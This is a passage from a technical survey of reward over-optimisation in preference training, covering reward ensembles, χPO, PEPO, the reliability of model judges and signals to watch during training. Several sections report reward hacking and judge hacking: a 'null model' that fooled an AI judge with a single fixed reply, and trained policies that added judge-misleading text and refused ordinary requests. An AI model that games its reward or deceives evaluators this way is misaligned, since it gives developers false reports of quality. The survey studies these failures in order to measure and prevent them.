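Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, like those of Coste and colleagues.

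All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on held-out pairs, but two that were pretrained separately disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. For best-of-n summaries at the largest size, a single reward model gave an average win rate of 85.3% over the starting model, as judged by a bigger reward model. An ensemble whose members shared pretraining gave 87.3%, and one whose members were pretrained separately gave 90%.

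In RLHF, separately pretrained ensembles also reached higher reward at a given KL divergence. In some runs, the judge's scores still fell as the training objective improved. This happened most with single reward models, and it happened with separately pretrained ensembles only at the smallest size. Scores from a second judge, PaLM 2, which was not trained on the preference data, showed more over-optimisation than the first judge's scores.

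Some errors were common to all the reward models in an ensemble. After RLHF for helpfulness, about half of the responses were lists, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for general quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on responses far from the training data, so their agreement there is not evidence that they are accurate.

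In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a matching result for the mean of n reward models. As n grows, the gold reward of the optimal policy approaches what the average of all possible reward models would give, with an error proportional to 1/√n. If that average equals the gold reward, the ensemble removes over-optimisation, but if it contains a shared bias, the policy converges to the biased result. The theorem describes the limit for large ensembles but doesn't show that five members are enough, because the constant in the error bound may reach about 5 billion with scores between −1 and 1 and a beta of 0.1.

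Under Bradley–Terry, each reward model in an ensemble can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt, which would make the lowest score across the ensemble meaningless. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair summing to roughly zero.

Running several reward models takes extra memory and compute, so some researchers try to get pessimistic reward estimates from a single model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) estimates uncertainty from a reward model that is already trained. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains the reward model to fit the preference data while giving low scores to the responses that a policy would select by sampling several and keeping the best-scoring ones.

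### Constrained RLHF

Another approach is to stop maximising a reward once it no longer tracks quality. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) use the term "proxy point" for the level of proxy reward at which true quality peaks. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using one reward for wording close to a reference reply and another for matching its intent, such as asking a question. As PPO maximised either reward alone, an average of other measures of text quality rose and then fell. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best levels when using both differed from the levels at which quality peaked for each alone.

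One version of their method keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference model while requiring each reward to reach its proxy point. Let vᵢ be the average of reward i and θᵢ its proxy point. The policy maximises

−KL(π ‖ π₀) + Σ μᵢ(vᵢ − θᵢ),

where the weight μᵢ rises during training while vᵢ is below θᵢ and falls when vᵢ is above it. Other versions hold each reward exactly at its proxy point or cap it there.

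With a single reward, this version amounts to RLHF with a beta of 1/μ that adjusts automatically. In the earlier three-response example with one overrated answer, the gold reward peaks at about 1.12, when the average proxy reward is about 2.7. With 2.7 as the proxy point, training would settle at that peak, with μ at about 1.1. But the policy would still follow the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, so the method would find the peak without raising it. With several rewards, the changing weights can also reach combinations that a fixed weighting would miss. Moskovitz and colleagues report better evaluation scores in their two-reward setting.

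Finding the proxy points requires some measure of true quality. Moskovitz and colleagues either fit a surface to the results of several runs or search for the points during a single run, checking quality repeatedly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* adapts the method to one learned reward model. Its proxy point is the most conservative of those found in several PPO runs, which have no KL penalty and are scored by a gold model.

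### Single-policy and all-policy concentrability

Theorists judge pessimistic methods by how many comparisons they need. When the compared responses come from the reference model, the concentrability coefficient of a policy is

κ(π) = E[π(y) / π₀(y)],

averaged over the policy's own responses. It is 1 for the reference model and large for a policy that favours responses that are rare in the data. Under a single-policy guarantee, the number of comparisons needed to match a good policy grows with that policy's own coefficient. Under an all-policy guarantee, it grows with the largest coefficient of any policy the model could represent, including policies that nobody would want.

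*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* illustrates the difference with four possible responses. With 100 comparisons, the example looks like this:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward | κ if the policy always gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | 0.005 | 1 | 0 | 200 |
| C | 0.005 | 0 | 1 | 200 |
| D | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Either B or C is excellent and the other is worthless, but the learner has to infer which from the data. About 13% of the time, neither appears in the data, so the wrong reward fits as well as the right one and no method can reliably identify the excellent answer. But A makes up half the data, so a good method should at least do about as well as always answering A. A single-policy guarantee ensures this with about a hundredth of the comparisons an all-policy guarantee would need.

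### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), introduced in the same paper, has a single-policy guarantee and differs from DPO in one term. Write w for the ratio π(y)/π₀(y). Where DPO uses log w, χPO uses w + log w:

loss = −log σ(β(w⁺ + log w⁺) − β(w⁻ + log w⁻)).

The full version also clips the difference between the two terms to the range that the true rewards could produce.

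The derivation follows DPO's but starts from RLHF with an extra penalty, the chi-squared divergence, which equals half of κ(π) − 1. This divergence controls how far errors in the reward can carry over from the data to the policy. Let e(y) be the error on a response and ε² the average squared error on the reference model's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the policy's average error satisfies

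E_π[|e|] = E_π₀[w · |e|] ≤ √(E_π₀[w²]) · ε = ε · √κ(π).

Penalising κ therefore constrains the policy where its reward estimates are least reliable. The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of w, which is too slow to constrain it enough there. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to exp(R/β) times as likely as it is under the reference policy, while under χPO the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are about 22,000 and 11.

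In the four-response example, suppose both methods have learned the wrong reward:

| Beta | DPO: probability of C | DPO: true reward | χPO: probability of C | χPO: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | above 0.99 | below 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

DPO does reasonably well at a beta of 0.2, but its policy soon collapses onto the worthless response as beta falls. χPO comes close to the 0.5 available from A and is much less sensitive to beta.

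The guarantee assumes that the network can represent the optimal policy and that the compared responses come from the reference model. The best beta also depends on the coefficient of the policy that the developer hopes to match. Because the developer must choose beta without knowing this coefficient, the bound on the shortfall grows with κ instead of √κ.

### DPO with a supervised term

A simpler change adds a supervised term to DPO, which rewards the policy for keeping up the probability of responses from a baseline policy:

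loss = DPO loss − α · β · E[log π(y)].

In practice the baseline can be the dataset's preferred responses. In the earlier example with contradictory labels, policies that give the three responses probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) have the same DPO loss. The average of −log π over the two compared responses is 0.69 for the first policy and 2.30 for the second, so the supervised term is lower for the policy that puts all its probability on those two responses.

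*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) derives this loss from pessimism. The policy has to do well against an adversary, who picks a reward function r that fits the comparisons but makes the policy look as bad as possible next to the baseline. The adversary minimises

η · (E[r(y)] − E[r(y_b)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)) + loss(r),

where y comes from the policy, y_b comes from the baseline, and η sets the strength of the pessimism. For a given r, the best policy's average reward minus its KL penalty is β log Z, as in the derivation of DPO. The baseline's average reward is β · E[log(π(y_b)/π₀(y_b))] + β log Z. The terms in Z cancel, leaving −η · β · E[log π(y_b)] plus a constant, which is the supervised term.

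The single-policy guarantee for this method requires a convex set of available policies, which means roughly that any blend of two available policies is also available. Neural networks don't satisfy this, and *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proves that the guarantee can fail without it. In the four-response example, DPO has to choose between a policy that favours B and one that favours C. The reference model writes B and C equally often, so a supervised term based on its responses has the same value for both policies. A convex set would also contain blends of the two, for which the term would have a better value.

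The term can still be useful without the guarantee. In Razin and colleagues' experiment on unsafe requests, for example, adding such a term prevented the fall in refusals.

### PEPO

χPO judges uncertainty from the reference model's probabilities, and the supervised term needs a baseline that the data cover well. Both can go wrong when other models wrote the data, as is common with public datasets. Barla and colleagues reran their three-response simulation with a reference model that gave the best response a probability of only 0.00025, although it still made up most of the data. χPO treated the response's high estimated reward as unreliable and chose a worse one.

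Barla and colleagues' own method, Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO), uses disagreement between policies instead:

1. Split the preference pairs into L separate subsets of equal size.
2. Train one policy on each subset with the loss −log σ(z + λ), where z is the margin in implicit reward. The small positive number λ supplies part of the margin, so each policy learns a slightly smaller gap than under DPO.
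3. Give each response the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.

For example, with three policies:

| Response | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Lowest | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Policy 2 alone favours C, so C ends up with little probability. (The full method also applies a correction for each prompt, which puts the policies' implicit rewards on a common scale.)

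Rejection sampling avoids the need to rescale over every possible text, which is impossible. It draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy gives that response, divided by the probability the drawing policy gives it. If the draws come from policy 2, A and B are always accepted and C is accepted a quarter of the time. Overall, 70% of draws are accepted, which is the sum of the lowest probabilities. The more the policies' probabilities differ, the more draws are needed.

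The proof shows that, with enough policies, the combined estimate of a response's advantage is unlikely to exceed the true one. PEPO's shortfall against any comparison policy is then at most of order

√(κ · exp(R) · |X| · |A|² / N),

where κ is that policy's coefficient under the actual data distribution, R the largest possible reward, |X| the number of prompts, |A| the number of possible responses and N the number of comparisons. PEPO doesn't need to know the data distribution. The result is tabular, however: it treats every prompt and response as a separate entry, with nothing learned about one from another. The number of possible texts is so large that the bound is uninformative for a real language model. A single-policy guarantee for general policies with an unknown data distribution remains an open problem.

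The theorem also requires at least 3.5 · log(|X| · |A|² / δ) policies, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. With one prompt, three responses and a 5% chance of failure, that means at least 19 policies. The language-model experiments used two to four policies.

Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and measured win rates over the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as judge. These are the results at each method's best epoch, with standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points:

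| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

With two policies for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for the 8-billion-parameter model, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off instead of dropping as DPO's did. Using more policies hurt the smaller models because each policy had less data. The researchers report that PEPO also performs well with Yi-34B, a 34-billion-parameter model.

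The flat curves may be partly due to slower training. Each policy trains on only 1/L of the data in an epoch and so takes 1/L as many steps, which could delay a decline. The policies also share a pretrained model, so they could share errors of the kind Eisenstein and colleagues found in reward models.

PEPO adds little training overhead. The policies share one frozen model and differ only in their small added matrices. With four policies, an epoch for the Llama model took 0.90 hours on four GPUs and 3.61 hours on one.

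PEPO takes a lot of compute to generate responses. As training went on, rejection sampling accepted almost no samples, and evaluating 805 prompts took about 80 hours on an A100 GPU. Most of the experiments therefore applied the minimum to each token rather than to each whole response, which cut the time to about 1.25 hours but still required every policy to process every token. PEPO also produces a sampling procedure rather than a single network, so it suits the last stage of training but not an intermediate one.

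### Distilling a reward model and moving the reference

Reward-model distillation, which Fisch and colleagues proposed in 2024, combines the two kinds of method. It first trains a reward model r, then fits the policy's implicit rewards to its scores on pairs of responses:

loss = (r(y₁) − r(y₂) − z)²,

where z is the implicit reward of y₁ minus that of y₂. The reward model thus sets a finite target margin for each pair, whereas IPO uses one target for all pairs and DPO has none. Developers can add pessimism by using an ensemble of reward models. Barla and colleagues note that experiments found this helpful against over-optimisation, at the price of a separate reward-modelling step.

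Trust-Region DPO (TR-DPO) updates the reference model during training so that it follows the policy. Yuan and colleagues cite evidence that this reduces over-optimisation. This may be because the moving reference stays close to the policy, where a direct loss's built-in restraint still works. But the policy then loses its fixed anchor to the starting model. Barla and colleagues class the method as a heuristic, because nobody has proved that it prevents over-optimisation. HyPO also changes the role of the reference model, but does so to correct wrong rankings.

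*Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes how training measures distance from the reference model. "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" mean nearly the same thing but can be far apart when distance is measured by token probabilities. The method therefore uses a trained discriminator to detect differences between the internal representations of the reference model and the model being trained, and penalises those differences. It improved results on AlpacaEval 2.

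Methods that collect new comparisons, such as online DPO, reduce the uncertainty itself. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a compromise called DR-PO, which restarts online RLHF from informative points in the existing preference data.

### Comparing the remedies

A remedy can raise the final score without preventing a later decline. The clearest test of a remedy is whether quality stays level as the KL divergence grows.

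| Remedy | Main assumption | Extra cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic reward ensemble | Members make different errors | Several reward models | Gold reward stays level against KL divergence; PPO also needs a small KL penalty |
| Separately pretrained ensemble | Members make different errors | Several pretraining runs | More reward at a given KL divergence, with some declines |
| Constrained RLHF | Proxy points are known | Measurements of true quality | Higher evaluation score |
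| χPO | Pairs come from the reference model | Almost none | Single-policy guarantee; win rate at best epoch |
| DPO with supervised term | Convex set of policies | Almost none | Win rate at best epoch |
| PEPO | Policies make different errors | Several policies at generation | Win rate levels off over epochs |
| Reward-model distillation | Reward models are reliable | One or more reward models | Reported to reduce over-optimisation |
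| Updating the reference | No formal guarantee | Changing reference probabilities | Reported to reduce over-optimisation |

Coste and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that quality levels off instead of falling, but they used simulated preferences and ensembles of small models. Eisenstein and colleagues used human data and trained each policy roughly to convergence at several penalty strengths, instead of following single runs. They found that quality could still fall, so pessimistic ensembles probably delay over-optimisation more reliably than they prevent it.

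Better results at the same KL divergence may also come from better optimisation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest reward any policy could earn at each KL divergence, on a summary task and a safety task. Best-of-n sampling came close to this limit, but PPO and DPO fell well short even after an extensive search over settings. A remedy could therefore move a policy closer to the limit without making its reward estimates more accurate.

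## How far can a measured win rate be trusted?

A win rate is measured on responses the policy writes, so it can reveal when the training loss is misleading. But most studies of the gap between loss and win rate use a language model as the judge in place of humans. The win rate also depends on the opponent and on a limited sample of prompts. The judge, opponent or prompts can each hide a decline in quality or falsely suggest one.

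### How often model judges agree with people

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges, including leading models from early 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons labelled by human experts, the judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of pairs, excluding pairs people called ties. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 figure of about 81% for agreement between people, also without ties. On this benchmark, a model judge agrees with a person about as often as another person would.

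Norman and colleagues argue that raw agreement flatters the judges, because some of it is due to chance. They prefer Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance can't explain the whole difference, though. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, which the agreement figure leaves out.

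Agreement also varies by task. In *DSArena* (2026), three recent judges matched human votes on only 66% to 67% of 500 comparisons of data-analysis agents, and their rankings of the agents aligned only loosely with the human ranking. The results in *Judge's Verdict* (2025) are more favourable, with 27 of 54 judges agreeing with people about as well as people agreed with one another, at a kappa of about 0.80. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that comparing a judge with a pooled human label can make the judge appear to match people on items where people disagree with one another.

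The direction of a judge's errors affects the measured win rate more than their number does. Suppose people would prefer a policy's response in 50 of 100 comparisons, and the judge disagrees with them in 20, for an agreement rate of 80%. If the judge turns 10 wins into losses and 10 losses into wins, the measured win rate is still 50%. If it turns 5 wins into losses and 15 losses into wins, the measured win rate is 60%.

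### Position, length, style and self-preference

Position bias is a judge's preference for the response shown first or second. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured how many more verdicts changed when they swapped the two responses than when they repeated the same prompt. The difference was 37 in every 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, both older judges, and at most 6 for five judges from 2026. Some of the models Norman and colleagues tested still had a strong bias. Qwen 3 8B's verdicts were 19 percentage points away from an even split between positions, yet it gave nearly the same verdicts each time it was run. Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels this bias.

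The evidence on length is less consistent. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (about 0.01 or less for every judge). *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other. On a scale where zero is neutral, Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred the longer response (+0.40), while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12). Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation in Norman and colleagues' study was 0.0025, so a judge can look unbiased in one test and biased in another. All five of the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalised padding, sometimes enough to reject the better response.

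Tone and formatting matter too. On questions with definite answers, the 2026 judges picked the better response 94% to 98% of the time. This fell to 77% to 84% on average when one response was padded or rewritten in an emotional tone. Some of the fall may be justified, because the rewriting could also have made the responses less clear. Rich formatting can sway both people and model judges, according to earlier research that Lukassen and colleagues cite, but not always equally. In *DSArena*, people favoured visually rich reports more than the model judges did, while the judges more often favoured analyses with more tool calls and generated files.

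Judges may also favour their own responses. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and all of them favoured their own, by an average of 1.22 positions, though the size of the effect varied. However, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge may choose its own wrong answer only because the question is hard. As a baseline, it proposes checking whether the judge is equally likely to choose a similarly weak answer from another model.

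### How length control works

Policies often write longer responses as preference training goes on, so a judge that likes length can report progress where there is none. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if the policy's responses were as long as the opponent's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(policy preferred) = σ(model term + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + instruction term).

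The model term represents the policy's general strength relative to the opponent, and the instruction term represents how difficult each prompt is. ΔL is the length of the policy's response minus that of the opponent's, s is the standard deviation of this difference, and φ measures how much length affects the verdict. The tanh makes the effect of length level off for very large differences. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over all prompts with the length term set to zero.

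For example, suppose the regression predicts a 60% chance of winning on a prompt where the policy's response is one standard deviation longer. That is 0.41 in log-odds. If φ is 0.6, length contributes 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.46. Subtracting this leaves −0.05, or a 49% chance.

Dubois and colleagues tested the length correction by asking GPT-4 Turbo for concise or detailed answers. Its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% without the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% with it. The correction also raised the win rates' rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' responses, from 0.94 to 0.98.

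The correction applies to useful detail as well as padding, so it may remove a real improvement that needs more words. The corrected score also still depends on length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing the requested length moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. Biases towards tone or formatting remain unless the regression includes them.

### The choice of opponent

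A very strong opponent wins on most prompts and a very weak one loses on most, whichever policy they face, and those prompts don't show which policy is better. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, ranked models by their win rates against each of 22 opponents. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on the opponent. The worst opponent was o3, the strongest model in the set, which beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Opponents of middling strength generally worked better.

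The choice of opponent can also change which of two policies ranks higher. Suppose that on some prompt a judge has non-transitive preferences, preferring policy A's response to B's, B's to the opponent's, and the opponent's to A's. B then wins against the opponent on this prompt and A loses. If there are enough prompts like this, B will have the higher win rate even if A would win a direct comparison.

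Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4 Turbo compare three models at a time. Its preferences formed a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, on 4.0% of prompts when the models clearly differed in quality and on 8.5% when they were similar. Checkpoints from one training run are usually similar, so they may be more prone to cycles. The cycles disappeared when the researchers averaged over prompts, but the ranking still depended on which opponent the models were compared against.

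One remedy is a round-robin tournament, which compares every pair of models and uses a Bradley–Terry model to turn the results into scores. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964. For 20 models, it needs 190 pairings, compared with 19 for a fixed opponent. A developer choosing between only two checkpoints can compare them directly.

### Sampling error

Even a perfect judge would give a slightly different win rate on a different sample of prompts. For a win rate p measured on n independent prompts, the standard error is

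√(p(1 − p) / n).

Near a win rate of 50%, this gives:

| Prompts | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3.1 | ±6.1 |
| 500 | 2.2 | ±4.4 |
| 805 | 1.8 | ±3.5 |
| 2,100 | 1.1 | ±2.1 |

Rafailov and colleagues used 256 prompts per checkpoint in their study of over-optimisation, so a difference of a few points between two checkpoints means little. The rise and fall in win rate is still credible because it recurred across losses, values of beta and model sizes.

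When two checkpoints are tested on separate prompts, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large as that of either win rate alone. A measured gap of 3 points reaches the 95% threshold only with about 2,100 prompts for each checkpoint. Even then, a true gap of 3 points would pass the test only half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 4,400 prompts for each checkpoint.

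Using the same prompts for both checkpoints helps, because some prompts are easy or hard for both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference question by question. If the two sets of verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, the number of prompts needed falls from 2,100 to about 1,070. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing, combined with averaging several responses per question, can reveal differences several times smaller.

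Picking the best of many checkpoints adds error. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each is tested on 500 separate prompts, the highest measured win rate will be about 3.4 percentage points above their true win rate on average.

Adding prompts doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of judge. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications because they ignored such choices. Suppose that changing the judge typically moves a win rate by 3 points. The total standard error is then 3.7 points with 500 prompts and still 3.1 with 5,000. The judge's error cancels when checkpoints are compared if it raises every checkpoint's win rate by the same amount, but not if the judge favours a style that becomes more common during training.

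### Over-optimising the judge

Choosing checkpoints by a judge's verdict is a mild form of optimisation against that judge. Suppose the checkpoints' true win rates have a standard deviation of 1 point and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. If both are normally distributed and independent, only a fifth of a checkpoint's measured lead is real on average. The more checkpoints and settings a developer compares, the more the winner's measured lead is likely to exceed its true lead.

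A judge's score can differ greatly from the quality of the replies, as an extreme case shows. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model" that answered every prompt with the same meaningless reply, which they had designed to deceive the judge, GPT-4 Turbo. The null model reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, where the best verified model had 57.5%.

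Judges have since become more accurate and less sensitive to order, but policies can now learn to deceive them through ordinary training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a 120-billion-parameter model as the gold judge, trained smaller judges on its labels, and then trained policies to score well with the smaller judges. When the smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first, the policies over-optimised them, and the smaller judges' scores approached the maximum while the gold judge's scores fell. Making the smaller judges larger delayed this but did not prevent it.

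Judges trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning seemed to solve the problem, since the gold judge's scores kept rising. But the researchers read more than 100 responses from one policy and found that it refused ordinary requests and added text that misled the judge. The same policy, based on Llama 3.1 8B, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. Using a different judge, new prompts and a pairwise comparison did not reveal the problem.

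Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar gap on school mathematics, where correct answers are known. Training a 0.5-billion-parameter policy against a 3-billion-parameter judge raised the judge's acceptance rate on the policy's held-out answers from 57% to 91%, but the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%.

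### What a second judge or a human sample adds

A second judge can catch errors peculiar to the first, but judges tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this with the effective number of independent votes,

k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ̄),

where k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.39 on a language-inference task, which makes them worth 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, two judges are worth about 1.4. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. Disagreement between two judges is therefore a useful warning, while agreement adds only modest support.

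Human judgements can correct the errors that model judges share. A sample of 100 has a 95% interval of about 10 points either way, so it is too small to separate similar checkpoints by itself. But it can show how the judge errs. Let q₁ be the share of true wins that the judge recognises and q₀ the share of true losses. The corrected win rate is

(measured win rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

In the earlier example, the judge marks 5 of 50 true wins as losses and 15 of 50 true losses as wins, so q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7. The correction turns the measured 60% into (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 50%, which is the true win rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides confidence intervals for a bias-corrected estimate and shows that, with an accurate judge, this estimate can be more precise than one from human evaluation alone.

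The human sample should include responses from every checkpoint in the comparison. Suppose a later checkpoint is no better but writes in a style the judge likes, so q₁ rises to 0.95 and q₀ falls to 0.6. Its measured win rate is 67.5%, and correcting this with the earlier checkpoint's q₁ and q₀ gives 62.5%, a false improvement of 12.5 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against sharing one calibration across models without justification.

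Developers also need fresh human labels to test a judge they have tuned to agree with people. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge prompt reached 80% agreement with human labels on the 15 cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

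## How can the gap between loss and win rate be detected in a training run?

Developers can detect the gap directly by measuring the win rate at several checkpoints and comparing it with the loss. Each measurement takes hundreds of judged responses, so they also need quicker signals to help them decide when to run one. None of these signals is reliable enough to justify ending a run by itself. Stopping on a false alarm can mean missing a real improvement, whereas a developer who saves checkpoints wastes only compute by training past the best one.

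The table lists the signals roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Signal | Useful for | Extra cost | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model's log-ratios | Direct methods | One pass over the data before training | Rejected responses are much more likely than preferred ones |
| Log-probabilities of held-out pairs | Direct methods | Almost none | Preferred responses lose a lot of probability |
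| Entropy and mass of the top ten tokens | Direct methods | A small calculation per checkpoint | Entropy turns downwards, or mass shrinks |
| Implicit reward against length | Direct methods | Sampled responses | Length explains much of the reward |
| Unfinished responses | Both | Sampled responses | Their share rises sharply |
| Outliers in the reward model | Reward-model-based methods | A specially trained reward model | Their share rises |
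| Training reward against a held-out reward | Reward-model-based methods | A second reward model | The held-out reward falls while the training reward rises |
| Reward accuracy on fresh pairs | Both | New responses and labels | Accuracy falls towards 50% |
| Win rate against KL divergence | Both | A judge's verdicts at every checkpoint | Win rate falls as divergence grows |

### Checks before training

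For a direct method, a developer can run the reference model once over the dataset and compute, for each pair, its log-ratio c in favour of the rejected response. Pairs with a large c can stay wrongly ranked even after the loss has fallen far. The same pass can produce the hidden-embedding scores that Razin and colleagues used to find pairs likely to cause displacement.

The pass also shows whether the data resemble the model's own writing. If the dataset's responses have a much lower log-probability per token than the model's own samples, other models or people probably wrote them, and the policy may soon produce text that the data don't cover. Some difference is normal, because a language model usually gives its own samples a higher probability than human text.

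These checks identify risky data, but they can't predict when the win rate will peak. A large c often doesn't indicate a problem, since it may only reflect a difference in length, and the policy may never generate either response.

### Log-probabilities during training

DPO training code usually logs the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. Logging the same figures and the raw log-probabilities on held-out pairs takes little compute. The log-probabilities are hard to interpret, though, because a moderate fall in the preferred responses' probability often accompanies a better policy.

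Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied how far this fall can go. They trained two of Cohere's chat models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss like the original SLiC's. They tried six settings of each method for up to one epoch. One dataset was UltraFeedback, with 62,600 training pairs, and the other was a private collection of over 100,000 comparisons on subjects such as code, safety and tool use.

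A private reward model measured quality by scoring each model's answers to 433 prompts, along with those of five competing models. The reported "win probability" is the average of σ(policy's score − competitor's score), which estimates the chance of winning without counting a judge's verdicts.

Win probability was usually highest when the preferred responses had a moderate log-probability. A quadratic curve fitted this relation with about 25% less error than a straight line, although a quadratic always fits the same points at least as well. Wider margins between preferred and rejected responses didn't reliably raise win probability. With DPO and IPO, very wide margins coincided with a falling win probability after about 1,000 steps. Adding a supervised term to keep up the probability of the preferred responses didn't remove the problem, because that probability can also be too high.

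The best stopping point depends on the task. On two sets of factual questions, models that gave the preferred responses a higher probability scored better. Part of this advantage came from a scoring rule that compared words. When the question was where Dakar is, "Senegal" scored 100% but a correct answer in full sentences scored only 8.7%. But the trend remained when GPT-4o graded the answers to one of the two sets, so a policy can lose factual accuracy while its win rate rises.

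In some tasks, any fall in the probability of preferred responses is a bad sign. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* compared 16 DPO configurations. One configuration's banking score collapsed to 0.01, and another lost earlier skills on airline and retail tasks. A wide margin could hide such losses, so the sign of the preferred responses' implicit reward was a better guide. The same fall can be harmless in summarisation, perhaps because a post has many good summaries, whereas an agent often has only a few correct actions.

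### Entropy and the ten most likely tokens

Shi and colleagues propose two signals to show when the fall in probability has gone too far. Both use the ten tokens that the policy considers most likely to come next. One is their entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

which is high when the ten probabilities are similar and low when one token dominates. The other is their probability mass, the total probability of all ten.

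An invented example with three tokens shows why entropy can rise and then fall:

| Stage of training | Token from the preferred response | Second token | Third token | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 |
| Late | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.57 |

At first, the preferred token loses probability to reasonable alternatives, and entropy rises. Later, probability concentrates on another token, and entropy falls again. The first and last rows have the same entropy, so the developer can't detect the problem from the level alone and has to watch for the point where entropy stops rising and starts to fall.

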